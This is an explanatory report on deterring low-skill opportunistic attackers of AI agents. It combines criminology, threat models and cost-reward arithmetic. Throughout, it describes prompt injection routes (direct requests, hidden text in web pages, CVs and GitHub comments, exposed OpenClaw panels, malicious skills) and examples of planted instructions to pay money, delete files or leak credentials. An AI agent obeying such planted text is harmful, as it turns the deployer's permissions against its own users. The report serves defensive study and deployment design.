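# Designing AI Agent Deployments to Deter Low-Skill Opportunistic Attackers

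## AI agents, attacks on them, and crime prevention by changing situations

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account, a code editor or a payment account. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. Outsiders can sometimes take control of an agent and act with whatever access the deployer gave it. Deployers can't prepare equally well for every attacker, so they have to choose which ones to design against. One proposal is to design mainly against opportunists, unskilled people who take an easy chance and leave when it becomes hard, rather than patient experts. It borrows from situational crime prevention, a branch of criminology that tries to reduce crime by changing the settings in which it happens instead of the people who commit it.

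### Why an agent can act against its owner

Definitions of "agent" vary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, defines an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system works in a cycle. The model receives standing instructions from its developer, known as the system prompt, and a request from the user. It may look up documents and reason about a plan. It then writes a tool call, which names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads, and the cycle starts again. If a user asks for the cheapest train on Friday, the model writes a search request, and the page of results becomes part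 of the text it uses to work out its next step.

A conventional program has separate channels for separate kinds of input. An agent keeps the system prompt, the user's request and the contents of a stranger's web page in one running text. Labels mark where each part begins, which helps, but the labels are only more text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely by using queries that keep commands and data separate. A language model has no equivalent barrier, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete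 fix. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* quotes a similar statement from OpenAI that the problem is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'".

A chatbot that follows the wrong instructions produces bad text, but an agent can also misuse real permissions. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer privileges tricks it into using its powers for them, and David C regards language models as inherently confusable deputies. He advises assuming that a successful attacker can do the worst that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. The potential damage therefore varies enormously between deployments. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the same malicious text may achieve little against an agent with a few narrow permissions, but may leak data or change systems if the agent can reach stored passwords and the whole file system. Deployers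 can control what an agent can reach much more firmly than how its model reads text, which they can only partly influence.

### Four routes of attack

Many of the public examples involve OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot and Moltbot), an open-source personal assistant that became popular in early 2026. It runs on the user's device and takes requests mainly through messaging apps.

The most obvious way to attack an agent is to talk to it as a user. A customer might tell a shop's support agent that its refund limit no longer applies and then ask for a larger refund. This is direct prompt injection, in which the agent's own user types text meant to override higher-ranking instructions, such as the deployer's. A closely related attack is the jailbreak, which the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines as a direct attack intended to get round restrictions on a model's output, for instance to obtain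 dangerous information the model would normally refuse to give. Someone can jailbreak a model without touching any deployer's property, while a customer who talks a shop's agent into a refund may not need it to produce anything the model's developer would forbid.

An attacker can also use indirect prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent will read while working. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it for interview. The attacker does not need to log in or speak to the agent, only to put text where the agent will read it. NIST notes that the victim is often the agent's legitimate user. The results can be far more serious than in the CV example. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer in which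 text on a web page caused OpenClaw to run a program. The program stored further instructions in the agent's future prompts, and the researchers could then send the agent commands remotely.

The third route is to find an agent that someone has left open on the internet, which takes no cleverness with language. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and its documentation recommends a secure tunnel for remote access. But according to MITRE, a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels on the public internet in January 2026, and could read the passwords and keys for connected services and give the agents orders through their chat windows.

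Estimates of the number of reachable OpenClaw instances have risen quickly. Censys, in *OpenClaw in the Wild*, counted 21,639 on 31 January 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* later reported 40,214, a count from the security company SecurityScorecard, which judged 63% of the deployments it observed to be vulnerable. By late March, according to reports collected in *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, there were about 500,000, with more than 15,000 open to takeover by known methods. These counts come from different groups using different methods, so they are not a reliable measure of growth. Censys searched for the title of the control page, which finds instances that strangers can see but not necessarily enter. Even so, although far fewer instances were directly exploitable than visible in the March figures, thousands were still easy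 targets.

Finally, an attacker can publish a malicious add-on and wait for people to install it. OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, combine a tool with written directions for using it. *VeriGrey* (2026), a study of methods for testing agents, explains that anyone with a GitHub account can upload a skill to ClawHub, the public skill library, and that an agent can add skills to itself. A skill advertised as a calendar organizer might also copy the owner's passwords.

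Researchers have found such skills in circulation, but only as a small share of the total. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from a snapshot of 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious by observing their behaviour, or roughly one in 630. One actor, using templates that imitated known brands, accounted for 54.1% of the activity. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 used the same trick, a harmless-looking task that first required the user or agent to install a fake component. Most of these skills then did what ordinary malware does, especially stealing passwords. The sample is narrow because it reflects a few large campaigns, so it is better evidence of what attackers have bothered to do than of what they could do.

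Most weaknesses in AI agent deployments may lie outside prompt injection, which gets most of the research attention. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classifies 521 OpenClaw weaknesses that users and developers described in Reddit posts and GitHub issues. Access problems, such as overly broad permissions, made up 35.3%, exposure 18.4%, and injection of all kinds 16.7%. These figures count reported weaknesses, not attacks, and people may well notice an open control panel more readily than a subtle injection. Even so, a deployer who guarded only against hidden text would miss many of the reported weaknesses.

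### Threat models and attack success rates

A threat model describes the attackers a system is designed to withstand, including their abilities and aims. NIST separates an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Goals include stopping the system from working, making it act wrongly, extracting private information, and getting it to produce something its owner forbids. Capabilities are what the attacker can access or change. A person who can only type into a chat window has what NIST calls query access, which is enough for direct injection. A person who can edit a web page or send an email that the agent will read has resource control, which is enough for indirect injection. Attackers' knowledge varies too, from those who know almost nothing about the model to those with complete access to its internal workings.

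These distinctions matter when choosing whether to design against opportunists or experts, because skill is only one part of a threat model. An email agent and a support agent may both face unskilled attackers, but anyone who knows the email agent's address can plant text in its inbox, while the support agent mostly receives text that people type to it directly.

Researchers usually measure resistance by attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. If 6 of 200 attempts cause an agent to forward a private message, the rate is 3%. The rate applies only to the attacks tested. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 papers on prompt injection attacks and found that 14 used automated search to improve the malicious text, yet tests of defences still relied mainly on hand-written templates. An agent with a low rate against templates may therefore still be vulnerable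 to automated search. Defences that lower the rate can also make an agent less useful. Some that the same team tested refused so early and so often that the agent could not complete complex tasks.

### Situational crime prevention

The criminological side of the proposal grew out of research on correctional treatment. In the 1960s and 1970s, the Home Office Research Unit, the British government's criminological research department, studied whether such treatment reformed offenders, and its findings helped to discredit the idea. The research also found that whether a youth ran away or re-offended while living in a probation hostel or training school seemed to depend more on how the place was run than on his personality or background. According to *Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1997), this suggested that if institutions could design out opportunities for misconduct, perhaps other people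 could do the same for everyday crime. Ronald Clarke became the approach's best-known advocate and, with Derek Cornish, worked out its account of how offenders decide.

Cornish and Clarke assumed that people commit crimes for ordinary things such as money, status or excitement, and that they weigh effort, risk and reward in doing so. They did not assume that people weigh these well, because offenders have limited time, ability and information, and their decisions may be quite rudimentary. Economists had already modelled criminal choices mathematically, but Cornish and Clarke thought that a careful maximiser was a poor model of the offender, because much crime is reckless and opportunistic. A thief who tries car doors until one opens is making a choice in their sense, without calculating anything. They also distinguished the gradual decision to take up a kind of crime from the much quicker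 decision to commit a particular one. The quicker decision depends heavily on immediate circumstances, so a lock or an alarm can affect it even if it does nothing to reform the thief.

Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson's routine activity theory, published in 1979, holds that a predatory crime needs a likely offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian, all at the same place and time. They used it to explain why residential burglary rose in the United States between 1960 and 1970 without assuming that more people had become inclined to crime. More homes stood empty during the day, and televisions had become easier to carry. An OpenClaw control panel on the open internet fits this pattern fairly well, because it holds stored passwords and nobody is watching it.

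Under Clarke's definition, situational prevention measures are directed at highly specific forms of crime. He cites research on burglary in a British city. Burglars after cash and jewellery mostly worked on foot in older houses near the centre, while burglars after electronic goods drove to newer suburbs and needed somewhere discreet to park. Better locks suited the first problem, and better sight lines over parking places suited the second. By the same logic, "attacks on agents" is too broad a category to design against.

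He also argues that the approach should apply to planned and deeply motivated crimes, not only opportunistic ones, and cites the near-elimination of aircraft hijackings by baggage screening. The theory alone therefore does not justify treating unskilled attackers as the main case. Justifying that focus requires evidence about who attacks agents and how they respond to obstacles.

The first edition of Clarke's book listed twelve techniques, all of which raised effort, raised risk or reduced rewards. The second edition added four that remove excuses. In 2003 Cornish and Clarke answered a critique by the criminologist Richard Wortley with a chart of 25 techniques in five families. Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher* reprints the chart. The new family reduces provocations such as frustration, peer pressure and imitation. The physical examples below come from the Center for Problem-Oriented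 Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*.

| Family | Physical example | Agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Raise effort | Steering column locks | Keep the agent's control panel off the public internet |
| Raise risk | Burglar alarms | Log the agent's tool calls and investigate failed ones |
| Reduce rewards | Removable car radios | Let the agent browse without the user's login details |
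| Reduce provocations | Rapid repair of vandalism | Quickly delete posts made by a hijacked agent, to discourage copying |
| Remove excuses | "Private Property" signs | State on the chat page what users may not ask the agent to do |

The agent examples in the first three rows are established security advice. Those in the last two are analogies, and nothing yet shows that they deter anyone.

### From streets to computers

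Computer security and this kind of criminology developed largely separately but often recommend similar measures. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019) reviewed both literatures in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* and found computing counterparts for all five families. Automatic software updates raise effort, and identity checks on money transfers raise risk. Backups reduce the reward of ransomware, in which criminals lock someone's files and demand payment, because a victim with copies has less reason to pay. Filters that remove abusive material reduce provocation, and clearly enforced site rules remove excuses.

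Some patterns of physical crime also appear online. Outdated sites built with the publishing software WordPress suffered repeat break-ins twice as often as updated ones, much as burglars return to houses with broken locks. Ife and colleagues are less sure about provocation, since a ransomware operation lasting several weeks is not a spur-of-the-moment act. But they also describe a user who finds a fault in a website by chance and is tempted to explore it instead of reporting it.

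Distance complicates the analogy. A burglar who finds one street well protected has to travel to another, but Ife and colleagues describe moving an online criminal operation as effectively free. The operator of a blocked server can change its address and continue. Some online offenders also study defences to beat them. Ife and colleagues conclude that measures against computer crime need to be hard to get round, or at least make doing so more costly, more risky or less profitable.

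## Who counts as a low-skill opportunistic attacker

A deployer who plans for "low-skill opportunists" is guessing how much an attacker can do, how long they will keep trying, and why they picked this agent. Often the deployer also assumes, without saying so, that the attacker wants money. Some of these guesses can be right while others are wrong. An expert may abandon a locked system as quickly as a beginner would, and someone with no technical ability may pursue one company for months. Because each guess needs its own evidence, the definitions below tie each one to something a deployer could look for in an agent's logs or in the malicious text.

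### Skill, persistence, selectivity and motive

Skill is the ability to devise an attack or adapt one to a particular defence, and its visible sign is novelty. An attacker whose text matches a published template has shown only an ability to copy, but experts also copy when that is enough. Logs can therefore only provide a lower bound on an attacker's skill.

Persistence is the effort an attacker spends on one target after failing. A deployer can estimate it by linking attempts from the same account or address, then looking at how much time the attacker spent and what they changed between attempts. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a small example from GitHub, in which an attacker sent one project the same hidden request twice, disguising its characters the second time to get past filters. Persistence can make up for a lack of skill. *A "sophisticated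 attack"?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) notes a common view among specialists that state-backed hacking groups are dangerous mainly because they keep trying until a defender makes a mistake.

Selectivity is how much the target's identity matters to the attacker. Opportunists choose targets that are easy to attack and will accept any equally easy substitute. The same attack text on hundreds of unrelated websites suggests low selectivity, while text that names one company's agent and its tools suggests high selectivity.

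Motive is what the attacker hopes to get, such as money, data, attention, revenge or amusement. The best clue to it is usually what the attacker tells the agent to do, but this is weak evidence. Six of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo confirmed in GitHub discussions sent data to services that security researchers use to prove an attack works. A thief could use the same services, and the victim could not tell the thief from a researcher.

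By these definitions, a low-skill opportunist has little skill, little persistence and little attachment to a particular target, and may have any motive. The word "opportunist" alone refers only to persistence and attachment to a target, so it can also describe an expert.

### Four hard cases

| Attacker | Skill | Persistence | Selectivity | Motive | Low-skill opportunist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
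| Skilled criminal scanning the whole internet | High | Low at each target | Low | Money | No: an opportunist, but a skilled one |
| Unskilled, obsessed former employee | Low | High | High | Revenge | No: unskilled, but not an opportunist |
| Customer talking a refund agent into paying | Low | Varies | Some: a shop they already use | Money | Yes, if refusal soon ends the attempt |
| Prankster | Usually low | Usually low | Low | Amusement | Usually |

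A skilled criminal looks much like a beginner at any one target. Collier and Clayton point out that criminals can do well by running a few known attacks against many systems, some of which will be vulnerable. But an expert who happens to find a valuable agent can decide to put in more work and do what a beginner couldn't, and a defender can't foresee this from a single failed attempt in the logs.

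A former employee who targets the company may know which tools its agent has and who approves the agent's payments. Making the attack harder may eventually exhaust this person, but it won't send them to an easier company, because they only want to attack this one.

The refund customer is harder to classify. A close parallel on GitHub involved a small game bot on the chat service Discord. The bot's owner had a coding agent build features that players requested, and one player's request for a new command included a secret award of a million points for themselves. Nakibly and Babo stress that the request was in plain English and needed no technical trick. A customer who rewords a request after every refusal is already carrying out a simple adaptive attack, without any expertise. But rewording takes seconds, so the number of messages makes the customer seem more determined than they are. Returning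 the next day or opening a new account is better evidence of determination.

Pranksters fit the definition well, but their lack of interest in money does not limit the damage they can do. Hidden text on the web includes instructions for assistants to talk like a bird and instructions to delete every file on the user's computer. Planted text can also stay online after its author loses interest, so its age is little evidence of the author's persistence. When Nakibly and Babo rechecked the 43 attacks in their study on 10 November 2026, 34 were still in place unchanged, some many months old.

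### How existing schemes grade attackers

The most detailed scale comes from a 2024 report on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. In it, RAND, an American research institute, defined five levels of "operational capacity" (OC), each combining the attacker's funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access. The table lists the dimensions each level captures.

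| Level | Comparable operation | Time | Budget for the operation | Dimensions captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Skill, persistence and, through untargeted attacks, selectivity |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security specialist | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Skill, persistence and, through untargeted or low-priority attacks, selectivity |
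| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Skill and persistence, with a hint of motive in "disgruntled employees" |
| OC4 | 100 experienced people with state resources | A year | Up to $10 million | Skill and persistence |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Skill, persistence and selectivity, since it covers only top-priority operations |

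RAND grades operations rather than the people who run them. An experienced hacker who sends out a completely untargeted attack therefore belongs at OC1 with the amateurs, but would belong at OC2 if they worked on one target for several weeks. OC1 fits the internet-wide scanner well, as long as a deployer understands that the level can include skilled attackers.

The scale fits former employees less well. RAND groups disgruntled employees with major criminal groups in OC3, although insiders usually have far less money and expertise. It does so because defending against either takes a similar level of investment. But a former employee may no longer have inside access, and could be an amateur in every other respect. In a follow-up report on protecting AI companies' research ideas, RAND found that experts considered attacks involving former employees, exposed passwords or badly configured systems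 feasible even at OC1. Such attacks need little technical skill because they succeed mainly through defenders' mistakes.

These definitions include almost nothing about motive, although summaries sometimes add it. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a web page by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the 2024 report, describes the low end of the scale as "opportunistic, financially driven criminals". But OC1 includes hobbyists and does not require a financial motive. RAND was concerned with the theft of model weights, so the scale also leaves out prompt injection that does not lead to running code, and the refund customer does not fit neatly on it.

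*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, grades attacks by intent. Text that makes an assistant produce an irrelevant recipe is low severity, manipulating a hiring decision is medium, an unauthorised payment is high, and destroying data is critical. Unit 42 chose intent because defenders rarely see which techniques succeed. The grades reflect motive and potential damage but not skill, persistence or selectivity, so a single line asking an agent to delete its database rates as critical even if it is very unlikely to work.

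NIST classifies attackers by goals, capabilities and knowledge, which covers motive and parts of skill, but not how long an attacker will continue or whether they would accept another target. None of these schemes grades all four dimensions separately. A deployer could use RAND's time and budget figures for persistence and Unit 42's levels for damage, but would still have to judge separately whether the attacker cares which agent they reach.

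### Why ordinary attacks get called sophisticated

Estimates of attackers' skill often rely on accounts from victims, police and security companies. Collier and Clayton argue that these accounts systematically exaggerate that skill. After attackers stole customer details from TalkTalk, a British internet provider, in 2015, the company said the criminals were "very smart" and their attacks increasingly sophisticated. The attackers were teenagers using SQL injection, a method older than they were, and the regulator fined TalkTalk £400,000 for failing to take basic precautions. Before the 2019 British election, a Labour Party official described "large-scale and sophisticated attacks" on the party's systems. Collier and Clayton describe the attack as a trivial flood of traffic, of a kind anyone could buy for a few pounds.

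They also describe a 17-year-old who copied a gift-voucher website and bought adverts that put his copy above the real one in search results. He took £6,000 in a week. Police and the judge called the fraud sophisticated, although each step was routine.

Almost everyone involved has a reason to exaggerate how skilled attackers are. Attackers gain status among their peers. A victim looks less negligent if no ordinary defence could have worked, and its IT department has a better case for more money. Police can explain why they failed to catch someone, or make an arrest look more impressive. Security companies can sell advanced products against advanced threats. Collier and Clayton do not think the exaggeration is always cynical, since many people don't know how easy once-difficult techniques have become.

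They sort the people in cybercrime into six groups, in roughly descending order of technical skill:

- researchers who discover new kinds of attack, most of whom are not criminals
- skilled intruders, including professional testers and state-backed groups, who mostly combine known weaknesses
- people who build tools or run criminal infrastructure
- entrepreneurs who use those tools in frauds, extortion and other schemes
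- beginners and petty fraudsters, who can follow a guide or use a paid service
- attackers with political or other non-financial motives, whose skills vary too much to rank

The entrepreneurs matter most for the definition of a low-skill opportunist. Collier and Clayton say they make up the vast majority of those who cause direct, serious harm, yet few have any real technical knowledge. They are good at marketing, choosing victims and running a business. A low-skill opportunist can therefore be a serious career criminal who works at fraud full-time for years but persists for only a few minutes with each victim.

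A skilled person who releases a tool can reduce the skill everyone else needs to carry out an attack, so an estimate of what unskilled attackers can do may soon be out of date.

Collier and Clayton rely on examples and earlier research, not a representative count of attacks. The prosecuted offenders they discuss may also be less careful than those who escaped prosecution. They accept that some attacks are sophisticated, including Stuxnet, the malware that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme. Still, their account of incentives is a good reason to look at what an attacker did before accepting anyone's description of the attack.

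### What people plant on the open web

In April 2026, Google published a scan of the public web for prompt injections. The scan used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly from static English-language sites. Google first searched for familiar prompt-injection phrases. It then used its Gemini model to classify each passage by its intent and by whether it fitted the rest of the page, which helped remove articles that merely discuss prompt injection. Finally, people checked the results.

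Much of what remained had little to do with crime. Google found pranks, helpful instructions for AI summaries, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. One site was designed to lure agents to a page that sent an endless stream of text. A few pages were designed to steal data, and others had instructions for agents to delete files. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* adds that some included instructions for an AI system to email login details to the attacker. Google saw few advanced attacks, and little sign that attackers were using the data-theft techniques researchers published in 2025.

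The malicious category nevertheless grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or thousands. The 32% measures growth in planted text, not in successful attacks or the number of attackers.

The scan also had large gaps. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and sites that require a login, and it doesn't include private email. The first filter searched for familiar phrases, so it could miss an attacker skilled enough to write something new. RAND similarly warns that advanced state-backed hacking operations often stay hidden for years, so counts of known attacks make them look rarer than they are. Google's results are good evidence that there are many unskilled attempts, but much weaker evidence that skilled ones are rare.

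Another large scan also suggests that copying is widespread. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 collection and added results from two services that search internet-connected machines. They confirmed 15,387 injections. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and the most common, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times.

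More than half of the injections were meant to disrupt an AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense. Another 1,521 promoted a product, person or source, including 48 for job candidates. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or an AI system's hidden instructions. Thousands more were defensive, such as requests not to reuse personal information or tests to expose automated visitors. In the Common Crawl results, site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections themselves. Many of these people were probably annoyed by automated scraping and had no interest in any particular deployer. Calling them all attackers would greatly exaggerate the number of people looking for an agent to exploit.

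Khodayari and colleagues also tested injections on 13 models summarising web pages. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models given plain text, but only 0.2% to 1.1% when the models received the page with its structure intact. Low-skill attackers can still succeed, especially when copied text can reach many agents with almost no effort.

### Reports of more serious activity

Unit 42 found pages with more harmful aims. In December 2025 it reported a scam page for "military glasses" that contained hidden instructions for AI advertising reviewers to approve it. The page combined several methods of concealment and persuasion, and Unit 42 believed it was the first real case of its kind. Other pages contained instructions for agents to buy running shoes, subscribe to a service, make a donation or send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 counted 22 techniques for hiding or wording such instructions across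 its cases. It knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a deployed advertising checker.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by the security company Forcepoint in April 2026, describes attempted payment fraud, theft of access keys, file deletion and diversion of web traffic. One of the ten examples is the $5,000 PayPal page that Unit 42 also listed, so the two collections are not fully independent. Sewani calls the page a weapon ready for immediate use because it specifies an exact amount, a payment link and the steps to follow. Those details are good evidence of what the attacker wanted an agent to do, but writing them takes almost no skill.

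Sewani also uses the word "sophisticated" where Collier and Clayton might expect it, to describe a page whose hidden text claimed that copyright law barred the assistant from answering and then asked for a poem about corn. Elsewhere, though, he says that one common way of hiding text requires no technical sophistication.

Sewani argues that similar templates on several sites suggest organised tooling. That is possible, but people also copy text from one another, and Khodayari and colleagues found pranksters and site owners using the same few templates on a large scale. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compared the Google and Forcepoint findings, concluded that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. These reports show that some people clearly want money or destruction, but most of the published examples would not require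 an expert.

### Attackers who choose their agents

On GitHub, by contrast, many attackers targeted a particular agent. Projects there increasingly use agents to sort bug reports, review code and make changes, and in many projects anyone with an account can write text that those agents will read. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, mostly from August 2025 to September 2026. They looked for text hidden from human readers rather than for familiar attack phrases, then used AI models and manual review to work out its purpose.

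They confirmed 2,281 pieces of hidden text aimed at AI systems. Two-thirds came from projects coordinating their own agents, and only 43 were attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. An AI model had labelled 1,019 of the candidates as attacks, but after manual review only 32 of those were among the final 43.

The attacks were rare but selective. Twenty-four addressed a specific agent run by the targeted project, and 19 targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker must have read the project's setup files. That took some preparation but not necessarily much skill, because the files were public. Nineteen attacks were attempts to steal secrets such as access keys, 16 were attempts to use the agent for a side job, and eight were attempts to falsify its decisions.

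One account made 11 of the 43 attacks. It posted the same bait in its own projects, asking any agent that came to fix a problem to promote the account first. Of the other 21 projects, 7 received more than one attack. The repeat attacks may have come from different people, but they suggest that a project can be attacked again after an attempt fails or is ignored.

Most of these people were not using throwaway accounts. Among the accounts that still existed, the median age at the time of the attack was 2.8 years. Some of the attackers may have been researchers or people seeking rewards for reporting security flaws, which would help explain the interest in famous companies. Many GitHub users are programmers, so attackers there may also be more skilled than those who try to fool a shop's refund agent. The findings show that selective attackers exist, but a deployer in another line of business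 can't use them to estimate what share of its own attackers would be selective.

The attacks also show no clear upward trend. Nakibly and Babo's complete record of new bug reports and code changes contains 15 attacks in June 2026, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September. The June count includes all 11 from the single account. When they replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Removing the hidden comments before the model read the text stopped all of them.

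These searches cover only public text, so they are poor at finding two of the hard cases. A customer who talks a refund agent into paying leaves the evidence in a private chat, and a former employee may use an internal tool or an email that only the company can see. Deployers hold the records needed to count such people.

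## How costs and rewards decide which agents get attacked

A deployer can't tell from past attackers whether the next one will target their agent. Security economists approach that question by estimating an attack's cost and reward. Someone who wants money should attack only if the expected reward exceeds the cost, so a deployer can try to deter opportunists by raising the cost or lowering the reward.

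### The attacker's sum

If one attempt, such as a conversation with a shop's refund agent, succeeds with probability *p* and a success is worth *R*, the attacker's expected reward is *pR*. For example, a 2% chance of $100 is worth $2 on average.

The attacker then has to subtract some costs. Each try takes time or money, *c*. Preparation, such as writing the attack or buying a tool, costs *F* once, and an attacker who makes *N* tries can spread it over all of them, so each try carries *F*/*N*. There is also a chance *q* that a try brings a penalty *L*, such as a closed account or a fine, which costs *qL* on average. Together:

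expected profit per try = *pR* − *c* − *F*/*N* − *qL*

*R* is what the attacker ends up with, which may be much less than what the victim loses. Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley explains in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them. Thieves therefore need accomplices who will accept a reversible transfer and send the money on irreversibly, and each accomplice is useful only once or twice. Herley cites anecdotal accounts of stolen passwords selling for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. By the same reasoning, an agent's stored bank password could be worth little to a thief who has no way to cash it in.

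Researchers have started to measure how much it costs to attack agents. *SecPO* (2026), a study of training models to resist prompt injection, ran automated attacks on an agent model before and after the training. Successful attacks took an average of 109 queries and cost $5.92 before the training, compared with 227 queries and $34.90 after it. These averages exclude the cost of failed attacks, so a real attacker would pay more per success.

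Preparing an attack can be cheap too. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes a system that automatically searches for prompt injections and saves what it learns for later targets. The search cost about $135, but a subscription to the coding assistant Claude Code covered the $115 for the model that devised the attacks, leaving about $20 to pay separately. Spread over 1,000 tries, the full $135 adds less than 14 cents to each.

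The attack success rate measures only *p*. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, points out that the rate counts a success the same whether it took one query or the attacker's entire budget. The study's alternative score gives less credit for slow successes. But in the study's experiments it reduced that credit by at most a fifth, and it counted steps instead of money, so it doesn't show whether an attack would be profitable.

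### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. A shop's agent can issue a $50 credit, and an opportunist has copied some text that might get the agent to issue one. The opportunist values their time at $20 an hour, so each one-minute try costs about $0.33. Preparation costs nothing, and there is no penalty.

If 0.5% of tries succeed, the opportunist needs 200 tries on average, and each success costs about $67, which is more than a $50 prize is worth. If 5% succeed, each success costs about $7, and the same prize makes the attack worthwhile.

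An expert spends $2,000 developing an attack that works half the time. Each success takes two tries on average and costs $0.67, which leaves $49.33 of each $50 prize to cover the $2,000. The expert breaks even after about 41 prizes.

| Attacker | Chance per try | Prize | Preparation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | 0.5% | $50 | $0 | A success costs $67, so the attack loses money |
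| Opportunist | 5% | $50 | $0 | A success costs $7, so the attack pays |
| Expert | 50% | $50 | $2,000 | Breaks even at about 41 prizes |
| Expert | 50% | $20 | $2,000 | Breaks even at about 104 prizes |

In the last row, the deployer caps credits at $20. The expert now needs more than twice as many prizes, and may not find that many before the shop notices. But the cap wouldn't stop an opportunist with a 5% chance of success, who still gets $20 for about $7 of effort. The deployer would have to lower the success rate as well, or cap the prize below $7, to make this attack unprofitable.

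An unlikely penalty raises an attacker's costs by less than its size might suggest. Suppose one try in 1,000 costs the opportunist an account worth $200. That adds an average of $0.20 to the cost of each try. If 5% of tries work, the cost of a success rises from $7 to about $11.

The result depends heavily on the expert's $2,000. If an automated search could produce an equally good attack for $135, three $50 prizes would cover the cost.

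### Repeated tries

A low success rate can be misleading if an attacker can keep trying. Each try fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 0.5% chance per try, 100 independent tries give about a 39% chance of success, and 1,000 give more than 99%.

Retrying doesn't make the attack profitable for the opportunist, because each success still costs $67 on average. But it does increase the risk to the deployer, since an attacker who keeps trying at a loss will probably succeed eventually.

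Real tries aren't independent, though. An average success rate of 0.5% could mean that an attack works on every agent once in 200 tries, or that it always works on one agent in 200 and never on the rest. In the second case, sending the same text 100 times to one agent leaves the chance of success at 0.5%. Passwords work in the second way. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) gives the example of attackers who all try the same ten common passwords. They all get into the same accounts and fail on the others, however many of them try.

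Agents fall somewhere in between, because a model's answers vary a little from one run to the next. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, allowed for this when they tested attacks on share-trading agents. They ran each attack ten times on each of 15 stocks. The ten runs on a stock tended to give the same result, so they counted 15 independent cases instead of 150. Two of their attacks succeeded every time on every stock, but with only 15 cases the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 78%.

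Attackers and deployers also change what they do between tries. An attacker who rewords a request after each refusal may improve their chances, while a deployer who blocks accounts after several failures reduces them. The formula is most useful as a warning that the success rate for single tries is a poor guide to how likely someone is to succeed over hundreds.

### Why many workable attacks never happen

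Florêncio and Herley wanted to explain why so many people ignore security advice and come to no harm. Surveys found that most people reused passwords, and one found that a fifth used a pet's name or a significant date. Yet Florêncio and Herley cite estimates that attackers hijacked the accounts of fewer than 5% of users a year.

Their explanation is that a mass attacker doesn't know in advance who has a weak password. The attacker has to pay to reach everyone, and the few successes must cover the cost of all the failures. Florêncio and Herley write the attacker's expected gain as:

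(1 − *s*) × (sum of *pᵢGᵢ* over all users attacked) − *C(N)*

Here *pᵢ* is the chance that a given user falls for the attack, *Gᵢ* is the attacker's potential gain from that user, *C(N)* is the cost of reaching *N* users, and *s* is the chance that someone else stops the fraud, such as a bank that notices a strange transfer. The bank's checks reduce the gain from every victim, so Florêncio and Herley suggest that better fraud detection may do more for a bank's customers than any precaution the customers take themselves.

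A customer with $100 in the bank and their dog's name as the password can be safe because too few other people make the same mistake for an attack to be profitable. Suppose 1% of customers use their dog's name, and an automated search can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack works on one customer in a million. If 100 attackers try this, they all reach the same few accounts, and the average gain falls by another factor of 100.

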